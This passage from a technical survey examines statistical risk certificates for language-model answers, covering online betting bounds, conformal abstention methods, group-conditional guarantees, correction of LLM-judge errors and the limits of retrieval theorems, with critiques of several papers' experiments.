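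Their test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, shows that meeting a long-run average target can mean little. Every online method met the 10% target, but the model was so often badly wrong that the ceiling stayed close to 1, the maximum possible loss. If the operator had sent prompts to a person whenever the ceiling was above 0.5, the model would have handled at most one prompt in a thousand on its own.

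### Betting on live answers

The gambler from the earlier betting bounds can also play on live answers, again starting with one unit of money and now betting that losses will be below α. After each scored answer,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + b(α − L)],

where b is the stake, which the gambler must fix before seeing the loss L. With α = 0.10 and b = 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. The wealth passes 10 after 48 correct answers in a row. Each wrong answer cancels the gains from about 12 correct ones.

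If the expected loss is at least α on every prompt, whatever happened before, the multiplier averages at most 1. The gambler's expected wealth then never exceeds its starting value of 1, even if the gambler stops as soon as it reaches 1/δ. Runs that reach 1/δ contribute at least 1/δ times their probability to the expected wealth, so their probability is at most δ, a bound known as *Ville's inequality*.

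The inequality limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ, so the operator can check the wealth after every answer and act as soon as it reaches that threshold. Hultberg and colleagues showed that an ordinary Hoeffding bound does not keep its stated confidence when the operator recomputes it every day.

When the data can shift, a wealth of 1/δ is evidence only that the expected loss was below α for at least some of the prompts so far. The expected loss may be above α now. If the 48 correct answers came before a shift and every later answer is wrong, the certificate was correct when it was issued, but under this test it stays in place after the shift.

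To detect a rise in the loss, the operator can make the opposite bet. With a stake of 1, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each correct one by 0.9, so four wrong answers in a row raise it from 1 to 13. But 100 correct answers reduce the wealth from 1 to 0.00003, and raising an alarm then takes about 20 wrong answers in a row. The operator can keep the bet sensitive by restarting it from time to time, but must divide δ among the restarts, so each one needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

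### Gradual drift and a change of dataset

Kotte compared a fixed answering threshold with the adaptive rule under several kinds of shift. To test gradual drift, Kotte calibrated the thresholds on the first 60% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, with news articles in order of publication and trivia questions grouped by source. The fixed threshold violated its target in 15 of 25 configurations (60%), and the adaptive rule did so in one (4%). In another test, Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common. The fixed threshold's violation rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive rule's stayed below 12%.

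To test a larger shift, Kotte applied thresholds set on news articles to social media or Wikipedia for extracting names, and thresholds set on trivia to search queries for answering questions. The target was an average loss of 0.10 among the answers given. If the models had answered everything, their average loss would have been between 0.40 and 0.84. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, as did the adaptive rule at each of seven step sizes, and both met it only where the models answered almost nothing.

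There is probably a sign error in the adaptive rule that Kotte tested. The printed update adds γ(α − e) instead of γ(e − α), so the system becomes *less* cautious after an error. Kotte's results look like what such a rule would produce:

- In the first transfer, the system declined only 1% of prompts, and its average loss over all prompts was about 0.52. The correct rule could not have exceeded 0.18 over the 1,287 prompts in that dataset.
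- In 14 of the 16 transfers, the system declined either at most 17% or at least 75% of prompts. With the wrong sign, errors lower the bar and lead to more errors, while correct answers raise it until little gets through.
- Larger steps made the average over all prompts miss its target more often, although they should have corrected it faster.

The correct rule would probably also have missed the target among answered prompts, because it controls the average loss over all prompts. When that average is 0.10, the average loss among answered prompts is about 0.10 divided by the share answered. Kotte's conclusion about large shifts is therefore plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The gradual-drift results are also uncertain, because if those tests used the same sign, the adaptive rule may have avoided violations by declining nearly every prompt.

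Kotte also tested a sequential monitor, which tracks the loss above each threshold and answers only when an upper limit on that loss is at most the target. The monitor receives the loss on every prompt, including those it declines. It had no violations in the 16 transfers because it declined almost every prompt. The abstention floor for these transfers ranged from 33% to 82%, so a target of 0.10 would have left few prompts to answer even with an excellent confidence score. With a target of 0.40, the monitor answered 56% of social-media prompts in one transfer without a violation.

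Kotte argues that seeing the losses on declined prompts is essential because, under arbitrary shift, a system that sees losses only on its own answers cannot guarantee that their average loss will always stay below the target. An adversary can make its first answer wrong. But an adversary can do the same to a system that also sees losses on declined prompts, since the first answer is scored only after the user has received it. Scoring declined prompts lets an operator test a threshold before using it, though it does not protect the next user from a sudden shift.

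The monitor's theorem is consistent with this, because it bounds the average expected loss over all past prompts above a threshold, whether or not the system answered them. Suppose 1,000 such prompts have an average loss of 0.02. The upper limit on the average expected loss is then 0.064 for a single threshold at 90% confidence, with the constant Kotte uses. If the data then shift so that every answer is wrong, the system gives 40 wrong answers before the limit passes 0.10 and the system stops.

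### Sixteen orderings of exam questions

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, apply betting to a specialist model used within one organisation, such as a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. They run a separate bet for each of 15 thresholds and use the most permissive threshold whose bet has reached the required wealth. Until a threshold qualifies, the system releases no answers.

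By their theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds α plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released. The proof does not specify the constants in that term, so the hospital cannot use the theorem to get a number for a contract.

The theorem also assumes that a threshold, once safe, stays safe. This assumption restricts the shift, and a sudden change could easily violate it. For less stable data, Khosravi and Huo offer a version that periodically cancels all certificates and restarts. Getting a new certificate takes about 100 to 400 prompts, and they suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 prompts under moderate shift. The system would therefore spend about 5% to 40% of the time declining every prompt.

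The tests of the method covered 16 combinations of target and question order, with ten runs of each. Twelve combinations used medical licensing questions and four used school mathematics. In some orders, easy questions came before hard ones.

| Method | Combinations with a violation | Combinations with no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| *Learn then Test*, threshold fixed in advance | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
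| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Answering everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The abstract says that the method never refuses every question in a test, but it did in nine of these combinations. The shift probably doesn't explain eight of them, which are the medical-question combinations with targets of 0.05 and 0.10, because the method also answered nothing at those targets when the order was random. It stayed within the target in all seven combinations where it did answer. The adaptive rule violated the target in nearly every combination, but it was not designed to keep the loss among answers below α at every moment.

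The test was easier than the word "adversarial" suggests. Three of the 16 combinations used a random order. The other 13 rearranged a single set of questions by confidence score. Harder questions therefore arrived in clusters, but an answer with a given confidence score was about as likely to be wrong as before. A shift that made high-confidence answers wrong more often would be a harder test. Khosravi and Huo also seem to have started counting violations only after 500 released answers, although they argue that a cluster of early failures would breach the hospital's contract.

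In another experiment, the models continued to train on their own verified answers while in service. Over 100 runs on five tasks, Khosravi and Huo counted no violations, and the system answered at least half the prompts on every task. The targets were loose, from 0.15 to 0.40. On mathematics problems with a target of 0.40, the failure rate among released answers reached 57.7% at one point after the first 500 answers. Khosravi and Huo did not count this as a violation because it was within the theorem's extra allowance.

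### The cost of feedback

A person or an automated grader has to score the released answers, and often the declined ones too. The adaptive rule doesn't need scores for declined prompts because it counts them as zero. In Conformal Selective Acting, the bet on a more permissive threshold needs scores for prompts that the current threshold rejects. If the operator scores only released answers, the system can never become more permissive. A system that starts with no certificate would then release nothing and receive no scores, so it would never start releasing answers unless the operator supplied scored examples from before launch.

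Scoring a random sample of prompts takes less work than scoring them all, but it slows the whole process. In a test on mathematics problems, Khosravi and Huo reduced scoring from every prompt to one in ten.

| | Every prompt scored | One in ten scored |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts before the first certificate | 70 | 705 |
| Share of prompts answered | 92.8% | 46.7% |
| Runs with a violation | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

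The theory predicts the tenfold delay. It also implies that sampling preserves the guarantee, so the rise in violations is surprising, though 20 runs are too few to estimate its size reliably.

If the operator also uses the scores to retrain the model, the weights in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* can account for the system's influence on its own data, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same and that the operator has a fallback already known to be safe. The feedback therefore accounts for changes in the system's behaviour but does not replace the assumption about what users ask.

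The timing of the scores also matters. If a reliable check is fast enough to run before an answer goes out, the operator can withhold every answer that fails and needs no statistical guarantee. Unit tests for generated code sometimes allow this. For medical or legal advice, it may take weeks to find out whether an answer was right. Suppose a service answers 10,000 prompts a day and the scores arrive a week late. A shift that raises the error rate from 10% to 30% would cause about 14,000 additional wrong answers before the operator received any scores from after the shift.

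## What does the certified number leave out?

A certified bound limits the average of whatever score the operator chose, for the system the operator tested. Even when the bound is correct and the test data do not differ from the calibration data, users may learn little from it about the answers they will get.

### Bad answers under a good average

By Markov's inequality, the share of outputs with a loss of t or more is at most the expected loss divided by t. A certified expected loss of 0.10 allows up to 20% of outputs to have a loss of 0.5 or more, or up to 10% to be complete failures. The share reaches 20% when a fifth of the outputs have a loss of exactly 0.5 and the rest are perfect, which gives a standard deviation of 0.20. If the operator knew that the standard deviation was only 0.10, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality would lower the 20% limit to about 6%.

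Kotte found complete failures, meaning outputs with a loss of 1, on every dataset for extracting names, answering questions and classifying texts. The only exception was the form-filling task, where no loss was above about a third.

Kang and colleagues concede that "generations with excessive risks can exist" under their guarantee, and suggest using more calibration examples to reduce such outliers. More examples would bring the bound closer to the expected loss but would not change any outputs. An operator who wants to limit bad outputs needs a bound on the failure rate or on the tail of the losses instead.

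### Groups and single prompts

The failures can also be concentrated in one group of users. If a group sends a share g of the prompts, its expected loss can be as high as the overall bound divided by g. Under a bound of 0.05, a group that sends 5% of the prompts can get a wrong answer every time if everyone else gets perfect answers. Under the running example's bound of 0.327, the same can happen to a group that sends almost a third of the prompts.

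A guarantee for each group requires scored examples from each group. If 1,000 examples cover 20 groups equally, each group has 50. With this smaller sample and δ = 0.1 divided equally among the groups, Hoeffding's margin rises from 0.034 for the full set to 0.23 for each group.

The groups cannot be as small as single prompts, because most prompts never appear in the calibration set, and without further assumptions their losses could be anything. To bound the expected loss on a single prompt, the operator would have to score many outputs for that prompt or assume that similar prompts have similar losses.

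Separate guarantees for each group help when the mix of groups changes. If the expected loss is at most α in every group, it is at most α for any mix of the groups, as long as nothing changes within them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models that answer or decline multiple-choice questions. When the mix changed, the error rate under a single threshold for all groups exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

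The method arranges the groups in a tree, for example by subject and then by difficulty. It calibrates a threshold for each group and divides δ among the groups. A question goes to the most specific group whose threshold it passes. On ARC Challenge, a collection of science questions, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22–37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro collection, those models either declined every question or still had some excess error in the worst group.

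The method admits any group with at least 30 calibration examples, which may be too few to certify anything. With a target of 0.10 and δ = 0.1 divided among five groups, even a group with no errors needs 38 answered examples to be certified. The method also tests 100 thresholds and chooses the most permissive one that passes, without correcting for the multiple tests, so its true confidence could be lower than stated.

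An average can also hide high losses for some groups in systems that save computation by sending some prompts to a model that answers without extended reasoning. In *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a method that controlled only the average loss exceeded the target for some groups, while a version calibrated by group kept the mean loss below the target.

### What the score measures

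The mathematics does not depend on what the loss means. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists accuracy, ROUGE and toxicity among the scores that *Prompt Risk Control* can use, and a bound on any one of these applies only to that score.

C-RAG's loss is one minus ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "The patient should take 5 mg of warfarin daily".

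| Output | Loss |
|---|---|
| The patient should take 50 mg of warfarin daily | 0.11 |
| Daily warfarin dose: five milligrams | 0.86 |

The tenfold overdose has a low loss because eight of its nine words match, while the correct answer has a high loss because it uses different words in a different order. A high bound may therefore reflect varied wording more than error, especially for tasks such as writing email subject lines, where two competent people would rarely choose the same words.

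*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that compares meanings. The loss is one minus the output's best BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, against several paraphrases of the reference. This treats a paraphrase more fairly, but it may still score "5 mg" as close to "50 mg", and the reference itself may be wrong or out of date. The paper also uses a loss from a model judge, which grades each answer for correctness, faithfulness, completeness and clarity.

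### The best of several answers

When C-RAG generates several answers to a prompt, it counts only the loss of the best one. The bound then certifies that the set tends to contain a good answer, but doesn't identify which one it is. Kang and colleagues used a single answer in their main experiments and up to 20 in others.

Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. Ten answers will all be wrong with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the system could have a certified loss of little more than 0.11. A user shown only one of the ten, chosen at random, would see a wrong answer 80% of the time. In general, if the best of k answers has an expected loss of U, a random one can have an expected loss as high as 1 − (1 − U)/k, which is 0.91 for U = 0.10 and k = 10.

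Scoring the best answer makes sense if something can pick it out before the user sees it, as unit tests can for some programs. Otherwise the operator should include the selection step in the system and score the answer it selects.

### When a model assigns the loss

People can rarely score thousands of answers, so many operators use another language model as the judge. The certified bound then limits the share of answers that the judge marks as wrong. Let c be the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the true error rate is R, the flagged share is

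F = f + (c − f)R.

The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a judge that flags 70% of wrong answers (c = 0.7) and 10% of correct ones (f = 0.1). The share of answers it flags understates error rates above 25% and overstates lower ones. If half the answers are wrong, the judge flags only 40% of all answers. With 10,000 judged answers, the simple Hoeffding bound would then be about 0.41, below the true error rate of 0.50.

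Solving for R gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

R = (F − f)/(c − f).

The operator estimates c and f by having people label some of the answers the judge has marked. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to improve on using the same human labels directly.

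Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of whether the error rate is below a target α. Write α′ for the flagged share that the judge would produce at an error rate of exactly α, which is f + (c − f)α. The model passes if the observed flagged share is below

α′ − 1.645 √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ),

where N is the number of judged answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers among the human labels. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. The last two terms under the root allow for errors in the estimates of c and f.

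The table applies the formula to 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, the sample sizes in the paper's main illustration, with a target of 25%. It assumes 20 of the 100 human-labelled answers are wrong.

| Evidence | Highest estimated error rate that passes |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 17.9% |
| With a judge that has c = 0.70, f = 0.10 | 15.1% |
| With a judge that has c = 0.95, f = 0.05 | 20.9% |
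| The weaker judge, if c and f were known exactly | 23.8% |

Using the weaker judge makes it harder to certify the model than ignoring it would, because 100 labels are too few to estimate the judge's error rates precisely. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps, and their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety broadly agreed with it. Prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and judge scores to the judge's average, often did better than their own test. Every practical method did worse than would be possible if the judge's error rates were known.

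The paper's abstract describes a guarantee for finite samples, but the theorem limits the chance of a false certificate to 5% plus terms of order 1/√m₁, 1/√m₀ and 1/√N, with unspecified constants. With 20 wrong answers (m₁ = 20), 1/√m₁ is about 0.22, so the theorem alone cannot establish 95% confidence. The paper recommends exact binomial bounds when failures are rare.

The operator can also limit the judge's mistakes directly. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and, if it is still uncertain, passes the answer to a person. Calibration on human labels limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. If that share is at most 5% and the human verdicts are correct, the true error rate is at most 0.05 above the judged one. A bound of 0.327 on the judged error rate therefore becomes a bound of 0.377 on the true rate. If each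 of the two guarantees holds with 90% confidence, the combined bound holds with at least 80% confidence.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates R, c and f together, keeping c and f within ranges suggested by the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The method reduces noise by allowing some bias, so its estimate of the error rate is better but is not a certified upper bound.

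The judge's error rates can shift too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the 1978 correction stays valid when the true error rate changes, as long as c and f do not. Suppose their example judge is calibrated on answers with a 25% error rate, at which it is unbiased, and the rate then rises to 50%. The correction gives 50%, while prediction-powered inference, using the old difference between human and judge scores, gives 40%.

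*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that c and f can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, c − f was 0.38 when Mistral Large judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3 12B.

| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
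| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same c and f for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate c and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Sharing the correction increased the error, because dividing by a small c − f magnifies any mismatch. An operator who updates the model therefore also needs new human labels for the judge.

### Changes to the system itself

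A limit on the shift in prompts does not cover a new model version, a new collection of documents for retrieval or a new judge. A Hellinger radius for complete examples covers the first two in principle, but it is useless in practice because two models rarely write the same long answer to the same prompt. The distance between their outputs can therefore be close to 1 even if they are equally good. The radius does not cover a new judge, which can give a different loss to the same prompt, reference and output. The expected loss can then rise from 0 to 1 while the distance between complete examples stays at 0.

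The simple remedy is to rerun the calibration prompts through the new system and score its outputs. The references can also be reused if the facts have not changed. For the bounds on twelve monthly releases to all hold at once with 90% confidence, Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 prompts rises from 0.034 to 0.049. Reusing the prompts works only if the developers never use the calibration scores to improve the next release.

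Users also react to the system. They may bring harder questions as they come to trust it, or share prompts that break it. Suppose a prompt that always fails made up one in 100,000 prompts during calibration, and grows to 10% of the traffic after someone posts it online. If nothing else changes, the running example's bound rises from 0.327 to 0.394. The operator could not have seen this shift when issuing the bound, because the release caused it. Kang and colleagues note that users' prompts form a time series, so keeping the calibration set current means collecting live queries, which requires computation and adds delay.

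### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the operator scores n answers and finds no severe failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper limit,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 1,000 scored answers is a severe failure, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A service with that record that answers a million prompts a day could still produce 3,000 severe failures daily. To certify a rate of one in a million, the operator would need about three million scored answers without a failure. Salem and colleagues apply the same calculation to their own results and note that zero violations in 500 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%.

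An imperfect judge weakens the limit further. If the judge catches only 70% of severe failures, a record with no flags gives a limit of about 4.3/n. If it also flags 1% of harmless answers, people will have to check about ten false alarms in every 1,000 answers.

Allowing for a shift has a much larger effect. At a Hellinger radius of 0.1, the formula sin²(φ + θ) raises a certified rate of 0.3% to 3.8%. Even if a model never fails under the calibration distribution, the operator can certify a rate of 0.1% only if the radius is at most 0.022.

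Sampling risky prompts more heavily helps if the operator knows which kinds of prompts are risky. If 1,000 prompts from a category that makes up 1% of the traffic produce no failures, failures in that category affect at most 0.003% of all prompts. The operator still needs a separate limit on failures in the other 99%.

Averaging severe and minor errors together hides the severe ones. Because no loss can exceed 1, a fatal dosing error counts no more than a wrong date if both have the maximum loss. Suppose the operator instead gives severe errors a loss of 1 and minor errors a loss of 0.01. An average of 0.003 could then mean that 30% of answers contain a minor error or that 0.3% contain a severe one. Counting severe errors separately avoids this ambiguity, though it does not reduce the number of examples needed.

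### Does retrieval provably lower the bound?

C-RAG's Theorem 1 states that, with high probability, a system that retrieves examples has a lower certified bound than the same model without retrieval. Theorem 3 extends this result to shifted data. Unlike these two theorems, Theorem 2 holds for any model and any bounded loss within the radius.

Kang and colleagues analyse a transformer with one attention layer and treat each example, however long, as a single token. They assume that the retriever distinguishes matching examples from others better than chance, with limited variance, and that the model without retrieval also predicts better than chance. They also assume that the model gives each matching example an attention weight of at least d.

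The probability that retrieval lowers the bound is then at least 1 − p_t − p_r, where p_t depends on the transformer and p_r on the retriever. When the document store is very large, p_r is about 25/(16k) for k retrieved examples, which is 0.10 for 15 examples and 0.31 for five. For a single example, p_r is above 1, so the theorem provides no information.

The assumptions also seem to contradict one another. The theorem requires k to be greater than 2/d, so with k = 15 examples, d must be more than 0.133. Attention weights add up to 1, so at most seven tokens can have a weight that large. One of them is the query itself, which leaves at most six matching examples, but the proof requires more than half of the 15 to match. If the weights are normalised in the usual way, as the paper's formula indicates, no system satisfies all the conditions.

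Theorem 3 has the same conditions on attention and requires a steadier retriever as the shift grows. It multiplies the retriever's variance measure, which must stay below 1, by about 2.8 at a radius of 0.1 and 7.4 at 0.2.

The proof of Theorem 3 also replaces the measured standard deviation of the losses with its upper limit of 1, so it does not compare the bounds that Theorem 2 would give. Suppose every answer without retrieval has a loss of 0.40, while with retrieval 35% of answers have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. Retrieval lowers the average loss to 0.35, but at a radius of 0.1, ignoring sampling error, the formula behind Theorem 2 gives 0.41 without retrieval and 0.50 with it, because the losses vary more with retrieval.

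The measured effect of retrieval is clearer. Kang and colleagues computed certified bounds without a shift for three models writing email subject lines.

| Certified bound | No retrieved examples | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.897 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.772 |

Using five examples lowered the bound by 0.10 to 0.12 for every model, but using only one slightly raised it for Llama-2-7b. The examples may have helped partly by showing the model what a subject line usually looks like, which would increase word overlap without making the content more accurate. The experiments with shifted data always used retrieved examples, so they did not test Theorem 3's comparison.

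An operator can decide whether to use retrieval without either theorem by running the same calibration prompts with and without retrieval, computing each bound with half of δ, and keeping the system with the lower bound.
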